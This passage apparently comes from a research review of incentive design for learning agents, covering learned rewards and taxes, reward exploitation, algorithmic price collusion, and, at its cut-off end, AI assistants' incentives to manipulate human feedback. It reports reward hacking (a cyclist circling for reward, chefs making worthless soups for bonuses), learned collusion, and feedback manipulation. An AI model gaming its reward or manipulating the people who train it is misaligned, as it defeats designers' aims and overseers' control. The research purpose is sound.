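Measures that are faster to compute can miss the behaviour that the designer wants to detect. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rotational Periodicity, which, with ten agents, is 20 times faster to compute than an ALT measure. It compares each agent's average wait between sole wins with the ideal wait of n − 1 episodes, compares its number of wins with a fair share, and averages the two results. Across 30 combinations of group size, agent type and rewards, it ranked the groups almost exactly as the ALT measures did.

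However, it gives AAAABBBB a perfect score. Agent A has three waits of zero between its wins and a final wait of four, so its average wait is 4/4 = 1, which is the ideal for two agents. B has the same average, with its wait of four at the start. ABBAABBA changes hands more often, yet it scores only 0.89. In a long game the average wait depends almost entirely on the number of wins, because an agent's total waiting time is the number of episodes it didn't win. The measure worked well in the 30 comparisons because the learners there mostly failed by winning alone too rarely, which changes the average.

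Papadopoulos and colleagues propose using Rotational Periodicity to shape rewards in future work. Two agents could then earn the highest score by each monopolising the jar for half the game. The paper also warns that a measure used for training is no longer an independent test of the behaviour it produces, so a designer would need a different measure, such as CALT, to check the result. (Agents that exploit a measure are a problem for incentive schemes generally, as a later section describes.)

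Even a sensible penalty can improve one aspect of coordination without improving the outcome. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) studied teams that choose among tasks in different places. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a step. Penalising these conflicts changed how the agents coordinated but had little effect on their reward from the tasks. Few conflicts may mean that the agents have divided the work well or, in some environments, that they are doing very little. Cardei and colleagues therefore also measure how many different tasks the agents take on at once and how quickly they complete them.

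## Have incentives made selfish learners cooperate?

Added rewards have made selfish learners share work, spread out over a road network and sustain a common resource. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with 2 to 12 agents, and in several of these the group earned close to the best possible total reward. The experiments differ mainly in how the designer, or the agents themselves, found incentives that worked.

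### Searching for the right toll

A designer can choose incentives by trial and error, letting simulated agents learn until their behaviour settles, scoring the result and then trying new incentives. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) does this with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. The agents learn from scratch in each trial, which takes a lot of computation, so the search has to work with few trials.

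One of their tests was Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose drivers can choose between two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 1 hour and a narrow road whose travel time in hours equals the share of traffic using it. If the traffic splits evenly, every trip takes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 hours. Then a shortcut that takes no time is built between the two narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver gains by using a wide one. Everybody takes both narrow roads, and every trip takes 2 hours. If the shortcut has a toll that drivers dislike more than an extra half hour of travel, they stop using it, so nobody pays the toll and the traffic splits evenly again.

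In the experiment, the agents sent all their traffic along the middle road when there were no tolls, and the designer learned to put a toll there that spread the traffic evenly. Mguni and colleagues then used a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads based on part of London. After 150 trials, the designer had chosen three roads for tolls, and the agents' total reward was much higher than without tolls.

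Incentives also steered 2,000 simulated agents that each chose where to locate. The agents preferred certain places but disliked crowds, as freelance taxi drivers might. Each agent responded to the density of the others instead of to every other agent separately, which kept the simulation manageable. With the added rewards, the agents' distribution matched the designer's target almost exactly, and in another test it followed a target that changed over three time steps.

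The designer in these experiments had to know the agents' own goals or have a good approximation of them. The theory also covers only Markov potential games, the multi-state version of potential games. Traffic fits this condition fairly well, but many other social dilemmas do not.

### Agents that learn to reward each other

Yang and colleagues (2020) didn't wait for the agents to settle between changes. In their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has one neural network for its own actions and another, its incentive function, for the rewards it gives to other agents after seeing what they do. Learning repeats four steps:

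1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's reward is what it earns from the game plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own earnings from the game in the second episode, minus a charge for the rewards it gave in the first.

For the last step, an agent has to estimate how its gifts affect its own earnings. LIO multiplies how much a slightly larger gift would have changed the recipient's policy in step 2 by how much that change would affect the giver's earnings in step 3. If there are several recipients, LIO adds up the products.

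The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. In this version, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and benefits its partner by 2, whatever the partner does. If the first agent gives the second a reward of g for cooperating and h for defecting, the second agent's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

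g − h − 1.

With g = 0.4 and h = 0.2, this is −0.8, so the second agent still moves toward defection. But its cooperation increases the first agent's reward by 2, so the first agent's updates keep raising g and lowering h. Once g − h exceeds 1, the second agent starts to cooperate more. The first agent responds to the second agent's gifts in the same way, and Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. In 20 runs with neural networks, pairs came close to the best total reward of −2.

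LIO agents also played Escape Room, the game described earlier in which pulling the lever loses 1 point and leaving through the door earns 10. They came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or rushed to the door, and ended with negative totals. Other agents could also give rewards but treated giving as just another action. They sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode, but a recipient may change its behaviour only many episodes later, so until then giving a reward looks like a pure loss.

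The hardest test was Cleanup, in which two agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing if waste builds up in a river, and an agent has to leave the apples to clean the river. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

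In the main version of LIO, each agent has access to the others' policies and learning updates. In a decentralised version, agents estimate the others' policies from their actions. This version also solved Escape Room but took longer. It still requires each agent to know what the others observe and what rewards they receive, information that rival firms may not share.

### A central designer that anticipates learning

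An outside designer can't count on the agents' owners to install LIO, so Yang and colleagues (2022) gave the incentive function to a central designer in a method called MetaGrad. MetaGrad follows much the same steps as LIO, but the designer tries to increase the agents' total reward minus the incentives it gives them. The method is named after the meta-gradient, a calculation of how changing the incentives would change the results of the agents' own learning steps.

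In Escape Room with five agents, two must pull the lever, losing 1 each, so that the other three can receive 10 each. The agents' total is then 30 − 2 = 28. If the designer gives each agent at the lever slightly more than 1, the designer is left with just under 26. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, the same calculation gives 50 − 5 − 5 = 40. MetaGrad came close to 26 in the first case and 40 in the second.

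These incentives were far below the 11 or more per agent that would make pulling the lever the best choice whatever the others do. MetaGrad instead relied on the agents learning to divide the work, which they did in these runs, though nothing guaranteed it.

The baseline, a designer that learned its payments by ordinary reinforcement learning, succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed on which its settings had been tuned. Like agents that treat giving as an ordinary action, this designer had difficulty because its payments affected the agents' behaviour only in later episodes. MetaGrad also did well in Cleanup, where one agent again cleaned while the other collected apples.

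MetaGrad's designer had access to the agents' policy parameters and learning updates. Yang and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead learn models of the agents from their behaviour. This could take a long time if the designer doesn't know the agents' goals either, judging by the game theory of uninformed designers covered in an earlier section.

### Learned taxes in a simulated economy

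*The AI Economist* (2020) applied two-level learning to taxation. In its simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, agents collect wood and stone on a grid, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with the work it does. A planner sets the income tax rates, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

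The main measure of success was productivity (the total number of coins) multiplied by an index of equality. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the next best option, a formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two rose by roughly 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tested the approach more extensively in the later version of *The AI Economist*. They first tried a simple economy in which 100 agents each make one decision, the kind the Saez formula assumes, and the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula gives. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner did better than the formula, even though Zheng and colleagues had searched for the formula's most favourable setting. The table shows the gains on one of their maps.

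| Gain over the Saez tax | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Average welfare, weighted toward low earners | 8% | 2% |

The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one agent's response to a tax has no effect on the others. In the four-agent simulation, only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When this rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, which reduced the income of the two least skilled agents as well.

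The planner could observe the agents' trades but not their skills. It also needed carefully staged training, so Zheng and colleagues phased in taxes and the penalty for working, and exposed the agents to highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise the rates. The agents still found ways to reduce their taxes, such as moving income between years. Zheng and colleagues describe the work as a first step that is not ready for use in real policy.

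*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that all the agents in the AI Economist share one set of learned parameters. If one agent's experience improves the network, every agent has the improvement at once, so no agent can learn a trick before its competitors do. The results are therefore limited evidence about independent learners, even though the agents have separate incomes. MetaGrad's tests in Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build have the same limitation, but the LIO agents had separate networks.

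A partial replication was less favourable to the AI Economist. Yang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt its main elements as a baseline for MetaGrad, using a smaller map and four runs per method. Even with staged training, their version ended up no better than fixed tax rates modelled on the US federal system. Without staged training, MetaGrad did better than both. With it, MetaGrad beat the fixed rates in three of four runs, but its score suddenly fell in the fourth. Yang and colleagues suspect staged training is hard to tune, so other settings might have reproduced the original result.

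In one MetaGrad run, the designer's early success was misleading. After 1,300 episodes, it had raised its score by taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were nearly equal, but the agents had not yet adjusted. As they learned that earning more was no longer worthwhile, productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point at around episode 8,900. The designer then changed the taxes, and productivity recovered while equality stayed roughly constant.

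### When the scale of rewards changes

LIO learns what to reward, but its experimenters capped the gifts, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If all the payoffs became ten times larger, each agent would face the same choice, but cooperating would lower its payoff by 10 and no permitted gift could make up the loss. Rewards can change in this way when a sensor wears out, demand rises, or agents move from a simulation to real equipment.

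*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called DRIVE, in which agents transfer reward to one another in amounts calculated from their own rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its latest reward. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and replies with the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If the first agent receives several replies, it uses the lowest.

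Suppose one agent in LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting while the other cooperates. The defector sends its reward of 0. The cooperator has been averaging −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward becomes 0 − 3 = −3 and the cooperator's becomes −3 + 3 = 0, so they swap payoffs. If both make the same choice, the difference is zero and their rewards stay the same. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with the original ones in brackets where they differ.

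| An agent's own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 (−3) |
| Defect | −3 (0) | −2 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns. Altmann and colleagues prove that this holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma, and that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding the same amount to them doesn't change it. Making the payoffs ten times larger also makes the transfers ten times larger, while adding 5 to every payoff leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged.

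The proof assumes that the cooperator's average has already fallen to the payoff for being exploited. After a long period of mutual cooperation, its average would still be about −1, so its reply to a first defection would also be about −1. That would leave the defector with about −1, the same as for cooperating. The penalty grows only if the exploitation continues. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that a single unlucky round would not trigger a large transfer.

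An earlier scheme called MATE uses tokens of a fixed size. With tokens worth 1, an agent that cooperates alone gets −3 + 1 = −2, the same as under mutual defection. If the original payoffs triple, cooperating alone gives −9 + 1 = −8 and mutual defection gives −6, so mutual defection is stable again.

Altmann and colleagues compared the schemes in four games, running each method 20 times for 4,000 training periods of ten episodes. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In two others, with two and four agents, an agent received a reward of 1 for collecting any coin, but taking a coin of another agent's colour reduced that agent's reward by 2. In the fourth, 12 agents harvested apples that regrew more slowly when fewer were left nearby. Without changes in scale, DRIVE and MATE achieved the most cooperation in the two-agent coin game and in both larger games. DRIVE was slightly ahead with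 four agents, and MATE with 12.

They then changed the scale of all rewards during training, in four ways:

| Change in scale | Effect on DRIVE |
|---|---|
| Steady rise to 5 times the original | Little effect |
| Gradual fall to about 2% of the original | Little effect |
| Start at 10 times the original, then a step up every 1,000 periods | Little effect |
| Shrinking waves that bring the scale down to zero three times | Brief drops in cooperation, then recovery |

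The other methods did worse. LIO's agents kept cooperating in the four-agent coin game but cooperated much less in the other games. MATE worked for only one combination, the steady rise in the harvesting game, and in some others its agents cooperated less than ordinary learners without incentives. Inequity aversion, which penalises differences in reward using fixed weights, never did better than ordinary learners in either coin game.

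This test is hard for methods whose settings the experimenters chose for the original reward scale. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stepwise change means that an agent gives up at least 10 in reward by cooperating from the start, while LIO's gifts can't exceed 3. A designer who knew about the change could raise that maximum, so the experiment doesn't show that learned incentives can't adapt. But DRIVE has the practical advantage that its designer doesn't need to know about the change.

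DRIVE's protection covers only reward changes that affect every agent equally. Suppose two cooperating agents each earn 1 per round, then the first agent's rewards double. The first agent sends a 2, the other replies with −1, and the first is penalized even though it has not exploited anyone.

### An allocation rule for people

In all of these experiments, programs stood in for the people or firms a designer might want to influence. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested a learned rule on human participants. In the game, a planner repeatedly distributes a common resource among several players. Each player can keep what they receive or return it to the common pool with interest.

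If players who reciprocate return 15 for every 10 they receive, the pool gains 5 on each grant of 10 that is returned and loses 10 on each that is not. With equal-sized grants, the pool therefore grows only if players return more than two thirds of them. If the planner gives nothing, the pool is protected, but the players have nothing to invest.

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to behave like human players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on these simulated players to maximise the players' total return. With real participants, the learned rule produced a larger surplus than two simpler rules, one that gave without conditions and one that rewarded only cooperation. The learned rule varied how much it gave with the size of the pool and temporarily penalised players who kept their grants. Koster and colleagues examined it and wrote a simpler rule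 that worked about as well and would be easier for a designer to explain to the people it affects.

The planner influenced the players only by deciding how much each one received, without seeing or altering their private goals. This is closer to the powers of a real institution than MetaGrad's access to the agents' learning updates.

### When the incentives stop

The simulations kept their incentives in place throughout, so they don't directly show whether cooperation would last without them. The games' payoffs suggest that it usually wouldn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting becomes the better choice again once the gifts or transfers end. An agent at the lever in Escape Room has no reason to accept a loss of 1 without a compensating reward. In the Braess example, a driver who uses the shortcut while the others split evenly needs 1 hour instead of 1.5, so removing the toll would bring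 the congestion back.

Cooperation could outlast the incentives if the agents stopped learning when the incentives were removed, because their policies would then stay fixed. It could also last in games like Stag and Hare, where cooperation is an equilibrium even without incentives. In DRIVE, once every agent cooperates and earns the same, all the replies are zero and no rewards change hands, but the agents must keep exchanging messages so that a defector would still face a penalty.

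### Unfamiliar partners

Incentives that work between agents trained together can affect outsiders differently. When Yang and colleagues (2020) paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent learned to pay its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. The pair's total was close to −3, better than the −4 for mutual defection but worse than the −2 that two LIO agents achieved. If the payment is just over 1, the ordinary learner gets about −3 + 1 = −2, roughly what it would get under mutual defection, and the LIO agent keeps the whole gain.

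An incentive function can also become unable to teach new partners. While training agents in Cleanup, Yang and colleagues periodically paired the apple collector with scripted partners. For much of the training, the collector rewarded a partner that cleaned the river far more than one that aimed at the waste and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too, probably because its regular partner no longer made this mistake. It would therefore reward a new partner for missing, even though that partner still had to learn the task.

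Learned taxes also depend on the population. In one set of maps, Zheng and colleagues varied which of ten agents started in the half with more resources. If the two most skilled agents started there, the planner that sought both equality and productivity set lower taxes on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84. Otherwise, it set higher taxes on the higher range. Taxes that suit one group of agents could therefore be wrong for another, even in the same economy.

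DRIVE requires partners to follow its rules. In a pair, a defector that doesn't send its reward avoids the penalty and keeps its reward of 0. In larger groups, a defector that does send its reward faces a penalty if at least one neighbour it has harmed replies honestly.

The test by Koster and colleagues is the best evidence that a learned incentive can work on agents that had no part in its training. But the planner was trained on simulated players meant to resemble people, so it was in effect trained for this kind of player.

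### Counting the cost

MetaGrad's totals of 26 and 40 in Escape Room exclude payments to the agents. The AI Economist returns all tax revenue, so its planner needs no outside money, and any loss from discouraging work appears as lower productivity. In the game with human players, the grants came from the common pool, so a planner that gave away too much would have less to distribute later.

Mguni and colleagues include a cost for incentives in their general formula, but the objectives they give for their two main experiments measure only how evenly traffic flows or how closely the agents match the target distribution. A traffic authority may not mind this omission, since tolls bring in money, but a company that pays 2,000 drivers to move would need to know how much it would spend.

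LIO's agents were trained with little or no penalty for their gifts in two of the three games. The weight on this penalty was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, where a gift of 2 therefore counted as a loss of only 0.0002. Yang and colleagues found that a high weight drove the gifts to zero before the recipients had time to respond. Giving can still be worthwhile when gifts count in full, since a gift slightly above 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to make the other player cooperate, which is worth 2 to the giver. But an agent has to keep giving until it discovers this.

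DRIVE's transfers balance between two agents, because the defector loses exactly what the cooperator gains, but they may not balance in a larger group. Suppose one agent exploits two others that have each been averaging a reward of −3. The defector sends them its reward of 0, and both reply with −3. Each exploited agent gains 3, but the defector uses only the lowest reply, so it loses 3 in total. The scheme has therefore added 3 to the group's total reward. A simulation can create this extra reward, but if the agents were exchanging money, someone would have to provide it.

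## How do learning agents exploit or defeat an incentive scheme?

Agents can earn high rewards without achieving the designer's aim. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in small circles near the start, because moving away carried no penalty. At a reward of 1 per metre of progress, a circle that takes the cyclist 5 metres closer and 5 metres back earns 5 per lap, for as many laps as time allows. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this, because it subtracts roughly as much reward when the cyclist moves away as it adds when the cyclist moves closer.

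### Bonuses for worthless soup

In a group, a bonus can reward the wrong action and go to the wrong agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied both problems in Overcooked, a cooking game for two chefs. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chef who has the onions from the chef who has the pots, so the first must pass the onions across. Delivering a three-onion soup earns the team a reward of 20, which the experimenters split equally. The game gives a chef a bonus of 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. But the chefs can start cooking with too few onions, and a chef who picks up the resulting soup gets the bonus of 5 even if the soup is worth nothing.

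Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion. The bonus amounts may explain this. Leaving dishes aside, the chef at the pots earns 3 × 3 + 5 + 10 = 24 for turning three onions into one proper soup, and the same 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 for turning them into three one-onion soups. With one-onion soups, the chef gets the first 8 after using only one onion.

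Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrite the reward function. Earlier methods of this kind usually give the model summary statistics from training, which show that a reward function fails but not which part is at fault. Their method adds a diagnostic program. In Overcooked, the program replays recorded moments of the game twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards. It found that the reward for picking up a worthless soup was 5 higher than for doing nothing. In a foraging game where two agents have to collect each item of food together, it found that the hand-written function rewarded an agent for approaching the food nearest to itself, even when this took the pair further from the food they could reach together.

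The table compares five ways of designing the reward. The scores are averages over five training runs and count only the reward for the task itself.

| Reward design | Kitchen with a dividing counter | Kitchen with two complete work areas | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written bonuses, shared equally in the kitchens | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Language model with training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
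| Language model that can also run its own tests | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the diagnostic program | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The diagnostic program came first in all three games, but some of its leads are small. In the divided kitchen, its advantage over the hand-written bonuses could be due to chance. Doubling the training time there cut its lead over the model with training statistics to 5 (168 against 163). Urgun and Gungor ran each search for a reward function only once.

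Their evidence about credit is much stronger. The language model first penalised worthless soups. The chefs stopped making them but delivered no proper soups either. They began to succeed once the model also gave both chefs credit for each useful ingredient in the pot and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. Urgun and Gungor then gave all the credit for ingredients back to the chef at the pots, without changing the team's total. The average score fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the other chef no longer had much reason to pass the onions.

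Better rewards can therefore cure this kind of failure, but removing the exploited bonus may not be enough. The designer also has to recognise a worthless soup when the agents make one, and Urgun and Gungor had to write a separate diagnostic for each type of game. Their agents shared a policy network, so the result applies less directly to fully independent learners. (Among language-model agents, cheating can also spread from one to another, as the next section describes.)

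### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

In a market, each seller's reward is its profit, while an online platform or a regulator may want low prices. Most of the earlier experiments tried to get learners to cooperate, but here cooperation between the sellers is the outcome that the platform or regulator wants to prevent.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let independent Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. Buyers tend to choose the cheaper product, but some prefer the other one or buy nothing. If there are 1,000 potential buyers, the demand formula gives these profits:

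| Prices | One seller's profit | Other seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 223 | 223 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 337 | 337 |
| One charges 1.60, the other 1.93 | 407 | 171 |

The Nash equilibrium price in a single round is 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.93. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sellers do better when both charge the high price, but each could gain for a round by undercutting the other.

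The two programs could each choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. They started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically charged somewhat less than the monopoly price but much more than the competitive one. With three or four sellers, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level.

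Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as learned punishment, which keeps prices high by making a price cut unprofitable, and distinguished it from high prices that persist only because the programs have failed to learn a better option. A firm would probably replace a program that failed in this way, but it has no reason to replace one that has learned to collude successfully.

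Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that Q-learning can lead to real punishment. Their two agents remember the last round and use the same table of estimates. They start by always defecting, but the table begins with optimistic estimates of what cooperation earns. Without exploration, learning then goes through three stages:

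1. Repeated defection lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Once it falls below the estimate for cooperating, the agents try cooperating.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation too.
3. Eventually they cooperate whenever they made the same choice in the last round, and defect if they made different choices.

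This final policy, called win-stay, lose-shift, deters defection if the agent gives the next round more than half the weight of the current one. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used at the start of this report, an agent that defects alone gets 0 instead of −1. In the next round both agents defect and get −3 instead of −1, after which they cooperate again. The defecting agent therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later.

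The proof also covers agents that explore a little, and Bertrand and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks. But the proof depends on the starting estimates and on the agents sharing a table. Without exploration, two agents with the same table always make the same choice, so neither finds out what it would earn by defecting against a cooperator. This setup is closer to one program setting both prices than to two rival firms learning separately.

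### High prices without punishment

Programs can also keep prices high when they have no memory and so can't punish anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how this happens in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two Q-learners start each round with 2 units of money each and can keep it or put it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. If g is 1.8, they get 3.6 each when both contribute and 2 each when neither does. If only one contributes, it gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. An agent earns 0.2 more by keeping its money, whatever the other agent does.

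Suppose both agents are contributing. Each occasionally tries keeping its money, gets 3.8, and raises its estimate of what keeping the money earns. Eventually one agent switches, and the other, now getting only 1.8, soon switches too. Once both keep their money, each gets only 2, so their estimates for keeping it fall quickly. But they now rarely try contributing, so their estimates for contributing stay close to what they earned when both did it. Contributing soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

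Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's reward depends on what the other does. In their model with matching starting estimates, cooperation can last only if the agents choose at random in less than

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

of rounds. For g = 1.8 this is two thirds, far above the 10% or less that is usual in such experiments. For g = 1.1 it is just under 10%, because the gain from keeping the money is larger and easier to detect.

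Coupling also appeared in simulated advertising auctions. Two advertisers could bid on three search terms, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three was a dominant action, but in 18 of 50 simulations the programs learned not to bid on each other's brand terms. This doubled each advertiser's average profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

A designer could break the coupling by paying each agent b for keeping its money. When g is 1.8, this payment raises the gain from keeping the money from 0.2 to 0.2 + b and lowers the limit on random choices to 1 − √((0.2 + b)/1.8). Agents that choose at random in 10% of rounds would stop cooperating if b were 1.3. But the designer would have to pay each of them 1.3 in almost every round, even though keeping the money is already the dominant choice without any payment.

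### How fragile is the collusion?

The response that Calvano and colleagues observed may not be punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. Prices again settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When one program was forced to cut its price for one round, the other again cut its price too, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

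But the other program usually also cut its price when the first was forced to raise its own. In 89% of pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. So their return to those prices after a price cut is weak evidence that they follow a rule for punishing price cuts.

A longer deviation would also have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and calculated each program's best response to its partner. Switching to that response would have raised long-run profit by 17.5% on average. The programs hadn't found these better strategies because they had nearly stopped exploring. When paired with a scripted seller that charged a high price until it was undercut and the competitive price from then on, 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

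Such collusion doesn't transfer to new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, without further learning, the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. In a similar earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning. Profits at first fell most of the way to the competitive level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. So if the programs keep learning, replacing a seller breaks up the collusion only temporarily.

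Prices also depend on other details of the training. Increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 200, without more training, lowered prices from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that exploring mainly low prices can also restore competition, but its results suggest that sellers with unequal pricing technology may collude more.

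These objections concern the explanation for high prices more than the prices themselves. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), simple programs that estimate demand and then choose the best price can end up charging more than the competitive price without any punishment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites real-market evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in two-firm local markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software but not after only one did. Most of this research covers markets with two sellers, and collusion is generally harder to sustain with more.

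### Sending buyers to cheaper sellers

A platform can change how much sellers earn by cutting prices, even though it can't change their goals. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, first consider a rule that shows buyers only the cheapest products. If sellers compete normally, buyers benefit even when the platform hides up to about 63% of the products, because lower prices make up for the smaller choice.

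Sellers that collude can defeat this rule. Suppose n sellers charge the same price and together earn 1 per round, and the platform shows one of them at random. Each earns 1/n on average. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest earns about 1 in that round, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. If a seller gives each round δ times the weight of the one before, continuing to collude is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ). This exceeds 1 whenever δ is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Programs that change prices many times a day have a δ close to 1, so the threat of lower future profits can deter them from undercutting. Buyers are then worse off under the rule, since the fall in price doesn't make up for the lost choice.

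Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that makes price cuts harder to punish. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra visibility in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. To take its customers back, a rival has to accept a much lower price. In theory, this makes collusion unsustainable even for sellers that value future profits almost as much as current ones.

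In simulations with Q-learners, the simple rule lowered prices but didn't always benefit buyers, though it sometimes raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by more than 35%. The second rule sometimes raised it by more than 75% and remained effective when the programs weighted future profits heavily. In their 2023 published version, Johnson and colleagues attribute the second rule's success to disrupting the way programs take turns attracting buyers and share the profits. The rule may therefore still work if, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue, the programs haven't really learned to punish. But it requires the platform to track past prices and treat sellers unequally, which competing sellers may consider unfair.

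### Showing learners what they missed

Spontaneous coupling is easier to fix. It arises because agents update their estimates for the actions they take and rarely revisit the others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it disappears if the agents also learn, after every round, what each of their other actions would have earned.

In the simplest example, two learning programs act as sellers with no costs, and each charges 2 or 0.5. They earn 1 each if both charge 2, and 0.625 each if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Without extra feedback, both can keep charging 2 indefinitely because neither learns that it could earn 1.25. With feedback, they learn this and switch to 0.5, so the price falls by three quarters without any payment from the designer. They also learn that a seller charging 2 would now earn nothing, so they have no reason to go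 back.

An auction platform can provide this feedback without publishing every bid. In a single-item auction, the losers only need to know the lowest bid that would have won, and Google already reports a "minimum bid to win" after its display advertising auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza want to reveal as little as possible because full disclosure might help bidders collude in other ways.

The proof covers games where each agent has a dominant action, and some others where agents can find the equilibrium by ruling out dominated actions one by one. It doesn't address learned punishment. Even with feedback showing that undercutting would have earned it 407 instead of 337 in the current round, a seller may keep its price high because it expects to lose more later if it undercuts.

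Giving programs less information may be an alternative way to stop them from punishing each other. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) analyses sellers that choose how much to produce. If their programs respond only to the last price, they can learn the competitive outcome under suitable market conditions. If the programs respond to certain more detailed records of the past, they never learn that outcome and may learn to collude, producing little in one state and punishing each other with high output in another. A platform therefore has to consider what kind of information it provides. In simulations by Hickok (2024), price recommendations based on a platform's private knowledge of demand reduced average consumer surplus by 31%.

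### Influencing the source of the reward

So far the agents have taken the reward function as given. When a reward function is learned from human feedback, one agent can gain by influencing the person who trains another. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with a hypothetical game in which two people each have an AI assistant. The assistants can make 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. Each person values the outcome at

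θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type and θ is between 0 and 1. The assistants don't know θ and have to infer it from what the people say they prefer.

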